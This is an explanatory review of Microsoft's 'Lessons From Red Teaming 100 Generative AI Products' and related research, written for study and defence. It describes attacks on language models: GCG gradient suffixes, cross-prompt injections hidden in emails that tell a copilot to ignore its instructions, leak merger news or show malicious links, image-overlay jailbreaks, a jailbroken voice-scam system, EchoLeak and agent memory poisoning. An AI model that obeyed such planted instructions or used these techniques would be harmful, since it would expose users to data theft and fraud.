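# Microsoft's "Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products"

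## The team, the paper and the evidence behind it

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe what Microsoft's AI Red Team (AIRT) learned from attacking more than 100 of the company's own AI products. The paper contains eight lessons, five case studies and a scheme for describing attacks, which the team calls its threat model ontology. The 26 authors criticize several habits in the field: concentrating on mathematically sophisticated attacks, taking a good benchmark score as a sign of safety, hoping to fully automate testing, and treating AI safety as a technical problem that can be solved once.

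### Red teaming and AIRT

Red-teaming something means acting as its enemy to find its weak points before a real enemy does. In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a Microsoft feature from July 2024, Ray traces the term to the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which red teams played the Soviets and blue teams played the United States and its allies. People in computer security adopted the term a few decades ago for specialists who attack a system so that its owner can fix it.

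*AIRT Wrapped* (Bryan, 2024), a set of slides by one of the team's leads, contrasts AI red teaming with traditional red teaming. Both involve attacking systems, but much else differs. Traditional red teams use mature tools to emulate real-world adversaries, and they work double blind, which in security means that the testers get no inside information and the defenders get no warning. AI red teams generally work single blind, and their tools change quickly. They also act as ordinary users, because a chatbot can cause harm even when nobody is attacking it.

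Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018. At first the team looked for ordinary security holes and for evasion attacks on classical machine-learning models, such as image classifiers. An evasion attack makes a small change to an input so that the model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, an image classifier labeled a panda as a gibbon. The team published its process, its taxonomy of failures and its tools.

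Then the team got early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, before the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022. "All of this intuition broke", Siva Kumar wrote in April 2025 in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*. He said the team's tools, taxonomy and processes no longer worked, and it had to reconsider what an attack on an AI system is, who carries it out and what damage it can do. He gives no example of a tool that failed, but many probably did because GPT-4's output was harder to score. A program can count a classifier's errors because the classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, but GPT-4 wrote open-ended text in response to any prompt, and whether that text is harmful can depend on who is asking and why. Siva Kumar's list of likely attackers now includes kids with "a creative potty mouth" and adults with bad intentions and little technical skill, as well as criminals and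 state hackers.

The team's staff changed as its job did. Forough Poursabzi had been leading a separate group of Microsoft researchers who studied whether generative models could harm people, deliberately or through flaws that nobody had noticed in training. The two groups combined, Ray writes, and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. Siva Kumar's later SC Media column also mentions experts in bioweapons and social psychology, and members fluent in 17 languages. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, a July 2026 announcement, Microsoft acknowledged that no single internal team can supply all the expertise and regional knowledge that the riskiest failures require. It gave unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents and began building a network of outside specialists who can join AIRT's work.

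The products AIRT tested were changing as well. They now included copilots, Microsoft's name for assistants that use a large language model (LLM) inside other software. A copilot may read a user's files, mail and web pages, and some can act on what they find. In 2024 AIRT began to explore how to red-team agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The next edition, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), reports that AIRT helped identify the main risks of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars in a customer's Microsoft 365 accounts.

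### From a talk to a paper

AIRT presented its conclusions to audiences before publishing the paper. Its 2024 talk at BlueHat India, a security conference, was titled *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* and had five lessons. The first covered traditional security failures, which the team still ranked above prompt injection. Another was that making AI safe involves trade-offs, which is not a separate lesson in the later paper. The speakers gave the example of a facial recognition model that relied more on clothing the more its developers tried to stop it from using faces.

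Late that year, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2024) presented an early version of *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, with eight lessons, at a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The full paper, with six more authors, appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 13 January 2025, and Microsoft released it as a whitepaper the same day. Its tone was slightly softer than the workshop version's. "Significant debate" over how to run red teaming operations became "many open questions", and the eighth lesson, that AI safety and security "will never be 'solved'", became a statement that the work will never be complete.

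| | Lesson | In short | Dispute it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand what the system can do and where it is applied | Start from the harm a product could do in its setting, then look for attacks | Which attacks matter |
| 2 | You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system | Simple prompts and attacks on the whole system often suffice | Which attacks matter |
| 3 | AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking | Benchmarks cover known harms; red teams also look for new ones | What each kind of testing can find |
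| 4 | Automation can help cover more of the risk landscape | Tools such as PyRIT, the team's open-source framework, can try far more prompts than people can | What each kind of testing can find |
| 5 | The human element of AI red teaming is crucial | Some outputs need an expert, a native speaker or a sense of how people feel | What each kind of testing can find |
| 6 | Responsible AI harms are pervasive but difficult to measure | Hate speech, bias and similar output turn up widely and resist counting | What each kind of testing can find |
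| 7 | LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones | Old software flaws persist beside new weaknesses in models | Which attacks matter |
| 8 | The work of securing AI systems will never be complete | Repair and regulation can make attacks costlier but cannot rule them out | Whether AI can be made secure |

The gradients in Lesson 2 are a model's internal derivatives, from which an attacker can compute an input that forces a chosen output.

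### The threat model ontology

AIRT tests chatbots, image generators and video software, so it needs one format for writing up very different failures. That format has five main parts.

The System is whatever the team is testing, from a bare model to a finished application. The Actor is the person the team plays. TTPs is a standard security abbreviation for tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a method used at that stage, such as a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. A procedure is the series of steps someone else would follow to reproduce the attack. The Weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the Impact is the damage that follows. The two broad kinds of impact are security breaches, such as data theft, and responsible AI (RAI) harms, Microsoft's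 term for harmful output such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a copilot that summarises a user's email. A scammer hides text in a message to the user, instructing the copilot to ignore its previous instructions and display a malicious link in its summary. The System is the email copilot and the Actor is the scammer. The technique is a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA), in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. It exploits a Weakness common to LLMs, which often fail to distinguish the developer's instructions from the data they are processing. The Impact depends on where the link leads, which might be malware or a page that steals data.

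Bryan describes a version of the attack that doesn't use a link the victim might distrust. The hidden text tells the copilot to search the mailbox for a particular merger and, if it finds any mention, to end every email with "Tahnkfully yours". The victim asks the copilot to summarise the message and draft a reply, then sends the reply without noticing the typo. The attacker sees the misspelling and learns that the merger is under discussion. In AIRT's format, the two attacks have the same System, technique and Weakness, and differ mainly in their Impact.

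The Actor need not be malicious. AIRT also plays users who run into a failure by accident, and in one of the five case studies the tester poses as a distressed person who asks a chatbot for help. A format built only for security breaches would have no natural place for a bad answer to such a user, even though that answer could do serious harm.

AIRT's job ends with finding the Weakness. The product teams have the resources to develop fixes, and a single Weakness may need several. Ray explains that a Responsible AI Measurement Team sits between AIRT and the product teams and assesses how much of a threat each finding poses.

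### What AIRT has tested

The team organises its work into operations, each of which may cover more than one product. Bullwinkel and colleagues count more than 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Their chart of the product mix, as described in SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, shows 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. About three quarters of the products were therefore systems built around a model, which helps explain why the authors care so much about the surrounding software. In 2021 AIRT worked mostly on application security. Since then its operations have increasingly probed for RAI harms, though the team still looks for data leaks and ways to run hostile code.

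Microsoft has since published two annual figures, 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. It describes the second as a 1.5-fold increase, which fits 100 divided by 67 (1.49), so the two figures almost certainly use the same unit. In its 2025 report, Microsoft refers readers to the paper for more detail on the operations, which suggests that the paper uses that unit too. This is less certain, because neither transparency report defines an operation, and the 67 may or may not include the "research operations" on emerging capabilities that AIRT also ran in 2024.

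If the units do match, most of the paper's evidence was recent. If the 67 operations were spread evenly over 2024, about 56 of them took place before the end of October, out of some 80 since 2021. Bryan reports about 100 systems tested in the previous year alone, which also suggests that the evidence was recent if his "systems" are roughly the paper's "products". The lessons would then rest mainly on the models and copilots of 2024, with little from the early years and not much on agents.

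The systems AIRT tests are also an unusual sample of what Microsoft builds, because the team takes the highest-risk ones. These include every flagship model on the Azure OpenAI Service (Microsoft's cloud offering of OpenAI's models) and every release of Phi, Microsoft's own family of small models. Product teams also do their own red teaming. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products between July 2025 and June 2026, many times the number of AIRT operations in a year.

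### An experience report from the vendor

The workshop abstract describes the team's insights as "qualitative", and that description also fits the full paper, which is an experience report by the vendor's own staff. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no success rates for their attacks, no count of findings and no method for choosing which products or harms to sample. The closest figure to a count is "100s of findings" in a year, from Bryan's slides. Some of this is missing because AIRT looks for failures and other teams measure them, but the paper does not include those teams' measurements either.

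The missing numbers matter more for some lessons than for others. One good case is enough to show that an attacker can break an AI system without computing gradients. But Lesson 6's claim that harms are "pervasive" is about frequency, and readers can't check it without knowing how many products AIRT tested for a given harm and how many failed. The same problem affects any claim that simple attacks do more damage than sophisticated ones. Since the team works on high-risk products, even a full tally would be a poor guide to ordinary ones.

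The five case studies cover a jailbroken vision model, an automated scam, a user in distress, gender bias in an image generator and an outdated component in a video-processing application. The paper does not explain how these five were chosen from more than 80 operations, and it names none of the products, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or find out whether Microsoft fixed the faults. The BlueHat India speakers did name some of the systems the team had examined, including Bing Copilot, Security Copilot, M365 Copilot, GPT-4, DALL-E and the Phi models, and they linked a few failures to a particular Copilot or model.

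The paper also has a clear conflict of interest. AIRT is independent of the product teams, but its members work for the company that sells the products, and the paper recommends the team's own tool. Still, a vendor gains little by inventing failures in its own software, so the examples are easier to trust than the generalisations. Few outsiders could have gathered those examples, because AIRT had GPT-4 months before the public did and tests many of Microsoft's products before release.

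## Which attacks matter: simple prompts, whole systems and old software flaws

According to Lesson 2, red teams should try simple attacks before gradient-based ones. There is also a good case for the opposing view, much of it based on one attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

### The case for computed attacks

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG as an automatic replacement for hand-written jailbreaks. The attack leaves the harmful request as it is and appends a suffix of about 20 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The attacker chooses a target opening for the reply, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, because a model that starts by agreeing usually carries on. The program then looks for the suffix that makes this opening most likely,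 which means minimising

loss = −log p(target opening | request + suffix).

Testing every possible token in every position would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would reduce the loss most, and shortlists 256 for each position. It then draws 512 single-token changes at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In the main experiments, it repeats this 500 times.

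Zou and colleagues also summed the loss over 25 requests to find one suffix that would work on many. On 100 new requests, such a suffix succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the open models on which they had computed it. When they tried suffixes from open models on commercial ones, at least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of requests to GPT-4, but only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. The GPT figures may be high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output.

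An attack like this needs no ingenuity once someone has written the program, and it can find inputs that no person would think of. That makes it useful for testing defences, because a defence that stops only known attacks can look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that in image recognition, gradient algorithms that need little computation break defences far more effectively than people can. Testing with gradients may even show what attackers who don't use them could do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies GCG to a malware detector, on the assumption that a real attacker could run much the same search by picking changes at random.

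### What real attackers do

AIRT found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons to start with the basic ones. First, gradient-based attacks take a lot of computation. At the settings above, a single suffix takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations of the model. Second, these attacks usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. Third, the model is only one component of a product, so an attack that works on the model alone may fail against a product with input filters and other software.

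The point about access is the weakest of these. Anyone can compute gradients on a model with public weights, such as Microsoft's Phi models, and the attacks GCG produces this way sometimes work on closed models too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) for evidence about real attackers, and Lesson 2 echoes its title. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. Most of these simply looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined 100 potentially adversarial pages by hand and found that attackers had cropped or masked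 parts of the page, stretched logos and used other decades-old tricks.

This is good evidence that crude methods work on a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because of how the pages were selected. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes what is probably the same detector, as the two papers share three authors. The detector compares a page's appearance with the websites of known brands and produces a confidence score. Pages with a high score are treated as phishing, pages with a low score are treated as benign, and those in between go to a human analyst. The 9,000 pages came from the middle group. A phishing page that fooled the detector completely would have had a low score and never reached the analysts, so the sample could have missed the most successful attacks, whether crude or sophisticated.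 The conference poster by Apruzzese and colleagues ends by acknowledging that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

They also argue that researchers poorly measure the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who is short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, but counting queries doesn't measure time.

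AIRT's own evidence about attackers comes from jailbreak forums. Siva Kumar writes in his SC Media column that the team scanned communities on 4chan, Reddit, Discord, X and elsewhere and found no computed suffixes, while hand-written jailbreaks such as "Do Anything Now" were rampant. He doesn't say how many posts the team scanned or when. Forums also mainly show what hobbyists like to share, and a criminal with a working suffix would have good reason to keep it private.

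Little new evidence seems to have appeared since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a 2026 paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to avoid detection.

The paper's first case study shows that a simple attack can work. AIRT tested whether a vision language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text, would help with illegal activities. The model usually refused when the testers typed the request, but it often complied when they overlaid the instructions on an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to insufficient safety training. The difference in the model's responses was evidently large enough to find by hand.

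### A harder test of published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the best later check on Lesson 2. Its authors took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and chose for each one the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used four methods:

- gradients, in the form of GCG;
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures;
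- an evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps rewriting earlier attempts;
- people, in a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Their results provide limited evidence about gradient-based attacks, because they ran GCG, which uses gradients, against only one defence. GCG succeeded against it 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Still, the researchers call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. On this point they agree with AIRT.

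But the automated methods that beat the defences weren't simple either. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro at its maximum reasoning setting to write new attempts, and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. A ready-made attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, whereas the search succeeded 75% of the time. On one model protected by Spotlighting, a defence that marks which parts of a prompt to trust, the ready-made attack succeeded 1% of the time and the search 99%. A red team that tried only existing prompts would have thought both systems resisted attacks well. Three of Spotlighting's six inventors also co-wrote the AIRT paper.

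At least one human contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that allow a comparison, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares many people with one run of a program. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The search beat two of them, and the third succeeded in 75%.

I would therefore split Lesson 2 in two.

The advice to do without gradients has held up well. The advice to prefer simple techniques applies less well to well-defended models, where a successful prompt may read like ordinary English but take hundreds of attempts to find. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show what can break a defence, not what criminals do.

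### Working backwards from the harm

Lesson 1 is about how a red team chooses among the many possible attacks. AIRT starts with impact, which comes last in its threat model ontology. It asks what harm a product could do, then works back to the ways an attacker could cause it. The potential harm depends on what the system can do and where people use it. The same language model could help someone write fiction or summarise patient records, and a mistake in the summary is much more dangerous.

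Some attacks work only if the model has certain capabilities. Larger models can often read instructions in base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but a smaller model may not be able to. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such a model "capability constrained" and consider testing it with advanced encodings a waste of resources. Similarly, a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of biological weapons may not need to be tested for that risk, they say.

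A capability that makes a model useful can also make it easier to attack. When AIRT tested the Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, and the paper suggests that this may make models more susceptible to jailbreaks. Siva Kumar made a stronger claim in 2025, writing that the team had found larger models easier to jailbreak and smaller ones "surprisingly more immune".

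Both observations date from 2024 or earlier, and results on newer models give mixed support for the second. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro on one undefended task, compared with 5.0% against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in their reasoning modes. On another task, the rates were 5.1% for Pro and 12.8% for Flash. General ability was also a weak predictor of resistance to attack. Without added defences, the automated search succeeded every time against both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, although Llama was much worse at the benchmark's ordinary tasks. It succeeded three quarters of the time against GPT-5 Mini, which was nearly as good as Gemini at those tasks.

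These were prompt injections, not jailbreaks, so the check is indirect. But it suggests that how a developer trains a model can matter more than its size, and a red team in 2026 shouldn't assume that a small model is safer. The point about capability constraints is stronger, since a model can't follow an instruction it can't decode. But small models can decode more as they improve, so a red team may need to run tests on a new release that were pointless on the previous one.

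### Old flaws in new products

Lesson 7 is that language models add new security risks without removing the old ones. In the paper's fifth case study, AIRT examined an AI application that processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. The flaw was in FFmpeg rather than in a model, and it allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly. By uploading a malicious video file, an attacker could potentially reach internal resources and gain privileges. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network so that a similar flaw in future would do less damage.

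AIRT's ontology covers this case and the jailbroken vision model in the same format:

| | Vision language model | Video-processing application |
|---|---|---|
| System | Vision language model | Generative AI application |
| Actor | Adversarial user | Adversarial user |
| Tactics and techniques | Access through the model's API; prompt injection to evade its defences | Scanning; exploiting a public-facing application; privilege escalation |
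| Procedure | Overlay instructions on an image and send it to the model | Scan the services, upload a malicious file and watch the response for internal details |
| Weakness | Insufficient safety training | Server-side request forgery through outdated FFmpeg |
| Impact | Generation of illegal content | Unauthorised privilege escalation |

Siva Kumar told CRN, in *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable*, that the team included the video case to show that traditional vulnerabilities "just don't disappear". The paper also cites work from outside Microsoft by Weiss and colleagues, who found that the encrypted traffic of GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot revealed the lengths of tokens, which allowed an eavesdropper to reconstruct replies and infer what users had been discussing. The remedy was to send the data more securely, since better safety training would not have stopped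 the leak.

Many failures are harder to classify as old or new. The speakers at BlueHat India mentioned credentials left in a Copilot's source code, which is a familiar mistake. They also described a jailbreak that led to code execution in Code Interpreter, a tool that runs code for a model, and another that could delete tables from a production database that had Copilot turned on. In the database case, the jailbreak was new, but the damage also depended on what the software had permission to do, which is an old problem.

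One of AIRT's operations combined several weaknesses in this way. The testers first used prompt injections in a low-resource language (one with little training data) to discover the application's internal Python functions. They then used a cross-prompt injection attack to generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the injections by hand. A test of the model alone or a conventional security scan would probably have missed this attack.

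EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot found outside AIRT, is a close match. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, the month the AIRT paper came out. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, an attacker could steal confidential data by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. The email looked like normal business correspondence and got past Microsoft's cross-prompt injection filter. The rest of the attack relied on more ordinary weaknesses in how the product filtered links, loaded images and trusted another Microsoft service. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

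EchoLeak supports Lessons 2 and 7 about as well as a single case can, since the attack needed no gradients and no single component caused the failure. But knowing the lessons isn't enough to prevent such flaws. AIRT said it had examined M365 Copilot by 2024, and the released product still had this one.

### Agents

Attacks on agents can do more harm because agents can act on what they read. In April 2025 Microsoft published AIRT's taxonomy of how agents fail, which separates security failures from safety failures, and new failures from those already seen in other AI systems. Its worked example is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in an agent's stored memory and later uses them to steal data. That version was largely a forecast, but in June 2026 Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories based on a year of testing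 deployed agents.

Cross-prompt injection remained the most reliable way in. The testers often combined it with memory poisoning, so one successful injection also affected later sessions. Many of their most damaging attacks began by getting an agent to reveal its tools or internal design, often just by asking. They exploited failures of human approval steps more consistently than any other weakness. These findings fit Lesson 2's emphasis on plain language and whole systems, although Microsoft again reports frequencies in words ("high", "very high") rather than numbers.

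One of the new categories extends the first case study in the 2025 paper, in which the user was the attacker. Agents that operate a computer through its screen can pick up instructions from text or images that look harmless to a person. The attacker in this category is whoever controls the content on the screen, and the user may be the victim.

AI systems also have old kinds of software flaws. The Model Context Protocol is the usual standard for linking models to outside tools. In 2025, researchers and vendors published 99 entries for software connected with it in the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities. An audit of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, found 512 vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker run code on a victim's machine after a single click. These counts can't show that old flaws matter more than new ones, because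 the CVE list is meant for software bugs and many weaknesses in models never get an entry.

OpenClaw's plugin marketplace also contained 336 malicious plugins, including password stealers disguised as trading bots. Unlike most of the evidence here, this comes from real attacks, and disguising malware is a very old technique.

### What would settle the dispute

More data of that kind would help most. A useful incident record would include how the attacker got in, whether a person or a program wrote the prompt, what access the attacker had and what harm followed. AI companies are best placed to collect this because they hold the logs, but even they would find some of it hard to establish. GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, so they should stand out, but some automated searches produce prompts that look just like ones a person wrote.

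Incident data would also describe only what attackers do now. Bullwinkel and colleagues say attackers rarely use methods that take more resources because most models are easy to jailbreak. If defences improve, attackers may have reason to use those methods, and a history of simple attacks would then be a poor guide to future ones. To find out which methods a defence needs to withstand, researchers would have to test gradient-based attacks, automated search and skilled people against the same products, with the same time and money for each. Nasr and colleagues came closest, but they tried gradients on only one of 12 defences, so that comparison has yet to be made.

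## What benchmarks, automated tools and people can each find

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with rules for scoring the answers. It provides the same tests under the same conditions, which a fair comparison needs. Once someone has built a benchmark, developers can easily run it on many models and repeat it after every change.

Benchmarks can also reveal problems, such as needless refusals, that a red team looking only for harmful answers could easily miss. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024) describes how Microsoft used benchmarks to choose which versions of its Phi-3 models to send to AIRT. One of these benchmarks, XSTest, has 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the prompts it should refuse, but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Llama 3 8B refused 81.5% and 2.4%, respectively.

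### Harms that nobody has defined yet

Lesson 3 is that red teaming differs from benchmarking. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure harms someone has already defined, whereas new capabilities can bring harms that nobody fully understands. They add that no single set of benchmarks can fully assess a system's safety, because the danger depends on where people use it.

A benchmark score may also measure something other than what its name suggests. DecodingTrust, another benchmark used in the Phi-3 work, includes scores for stereotype bias and machine ethics. Haider and colleagues point out that these scores mostly reflect how well a model recognises a problem in a prompt. A model that recognises stereotypes in prompts could still produce them in its own responses.

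In the second case study, AIRT asked how a scammer might use language models' improving ability to persuade. The testers wrote a jailbreak that described persuasion techniques a state-of-the-art language model could use and assured the model that no user would be harmed. They then connected the model to two readily available tools. One turned the victim's speech into text, and the other read the model's replies aloud in a realistic voice whose tone the testers could control. The combined system could carry on a scam conversation without a human scammer.

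AIRT's proof of concept showed that someone could build the scam system from existing parts, but AIRT didn't measure how many people would believe it or hand over money. A benchmark of text prompts probably wouldn't have revealed the danger, which came from combining the model with other tools. Now that AIRT has described the scam, benchmark designers could test whether other models accept the same instructions. Measuring how well the scam persuades people would take an experiment with volunteers.

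Lu, Gu and colleagues (2025) say in *DREAM* that existing benchmarks for agents mostly use static, single-turn tests, which miss attacks that adapt over many steps. Benchmark designers can fix that, and one of Microsoft's internal benchmarks for Phi-3 already used GPT-4 to play an adversary over several turns. The argument about undefined harms is stronger, because designers can't write a test for a harm that hasn't occurred to them.

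### How PyRIT works

People can look for new harms, but they are slow, and AIRT had too many products to test everything by hand. Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Siva Kumar told IT Brew that an agent may refuse an attack twice and comply the third time. Software can repeat a test enough times to estimate how often the model fails, and can try far more variations than a person.

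Microsoft (2024) released its own software for this, PyRIT, as an open-source framework. The tool's documentation, including Microsoft's *Architecture*, describes a set of interchangeable parts. A typical test goes as follows:

1. The tester sets an objective, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail.
2. The tester writes seed prompts or takes them from PyRIT's datasets.
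3. Converters change the prompts, for example by translating them, encoding them in base64 or placing the text on an image. The tester can combine several converters.
4. An attack strategy determines how to use the prompts. A single-turn strategy sends one message, while a multi-turn strategy such as Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates.
5. PyRIT sends the result to the target. This is usually a model, but in a cross-prompt injection test it may be a storage account whose files the model will read later.
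6. A scorer checks whether the system blocked the prompt or the attack achieved its objective. In a multi-turn attack, the next message depends on the score.

A person can edit PyRIT's attack prompt and decide the final score, according to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. When AIRT tested Phi-3, GPT-4 played an unskilled user in conversations of five or eight turns, and staff then corrected mistakes in PyRIT's scores. Staff also carried out Crescendo-style conversations by hand, which PyRIT can now automate.

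In Lesson 4, Bullwinkel and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that automation helps a red team cover more of the possible risks. When Microsoft released PyRIT, it said the tool was not a "replacement" for manual red teaming, as ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems* reported. PyRIT could also help attackers, because it can use uncensored versions of models like GPT-4 to jailbreak a target automatically. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful tool can do more damage as well as more good.

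### Experts, languages and users in distress

Lesson 5 is that people should stay in charge, partly because someone has to judge the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models judge simple tasks well, such as recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content, but consider them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several operations, AIRT needed outside experts to assess content that neither its own staff nor a model could evaluate. The paper doesn't compare experts' scores with models', though, and it covers work only up to 2024. Newer models may well be better judges in some of these fields.

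Language and culture are another reason to involve people. In 2024 AIRT tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a multilingual model, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Fluent speakers manually tried the same harmful requests in each language, then well-known jailbreaks, then role-play over several turns. Microsoft had done the safety training only in English, yet the model typically refused direct requests and resisted the common jailbreaks in all four languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that these behaviours transferred "surprisingly well". Haider and colleagues also report that role-play led the model to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English, which Bullwinkel and colleagues leave out.

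On XSafety, a benchmark with about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, the same model refused 87.8% of prompts in Spanish but only 65.9% in Chinese. Human testers, by contrast, had found its safety behaviour similar across languages, with slightly more refusals in English. Both results can be right, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a harmless answer. On an internal benchmark, the model continued harmful content at almost the same rate in Chinese (0.7%) and Spanish (0.8%). Only XSafety revealed the 22-point gap in refusals, and nobody could have inferred the role-play weakness from either benchmark's scores.

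The test covered no low-resource languages. Translated prompts can also miss harms specific to a culture, and the authors want red teams to redefine harm for different political and cultural settings.

In the third case study, AIRT's testers posed as people in distress. One character had lost a loved one, another wanted mental health advice and another expressed an intention to self-harm. The testers held multi-turn conversations with a chatbot, because a reply can contain nothing obviously forbidden and still be wrong for the person receiving it. AIRT was also developing guidelines with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines include scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and possible harms arranged by severity. The case study doesn't include the chatbot's replies, so it is better evidence of how to test for this harm than of how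 often it occurs.

Some of this work is now moving into policy and benchmarks. Microsoft reported in 2026 that it had adopted a Sensitive Interactions Policy, which sets limits meant to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with a chatbot. It is also working with MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, on shared tests for crisis prevention and unqualified advice. Lesson 3 describes roughly this path from open-ended testing to a benchmark.

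This kind of testing can be hard on testers, who may see a lot of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues say red teams need to let people disengage and should support their mental health. Better automated scoring might reduce how much of this material people have to read.

### Why harmful output is hard to count

According to Lesson 6, a tester who finds a prompt that produces a harmful reply still doesn't know how often that prompt or similar ones would work, why it worked, or whether other people would call the reply harmful. Security flaws in traditional software are usually easier to reproduce, explain and rate. The difference is smaller for security flaws in AI systems, since a prompt injection may also work only some of the time.

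Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone deliberately extracts it. They don't explain why, but the ordinary user didn't choose to see it, and a failure that needs no attacker can affect many more people. But some content, such as instructions for making a weapon, is more dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted it.

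The fourth case study concerns accidental harm. AIRT gave an image generator prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss", which leave gender open. It ran each prompt 50 times, and people labelled the genders in the images. The paper includes four images from a prompt about a secretary and a boss, but no tallies, so readers can't tell how strong the bias was. Even with tallies, they would need to agree on a standard for an unbiased generator, such as showing equal numbers of men and women or matching their actual shares of the job.

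Fifty runs can reveal a large bias, but they can easily miss a rare harm. As an illustration (these are not AIRT's data), suppose a tester runs one prompt 50 times and sees no harmful result. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^50. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

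If users sent that prompt 10,000 times a day, a 5.8% rate would mean 580 harmful results a day. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean runs for this prompt alone, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. Needing so many runs is a good reason to automate, provided that software can score the results.

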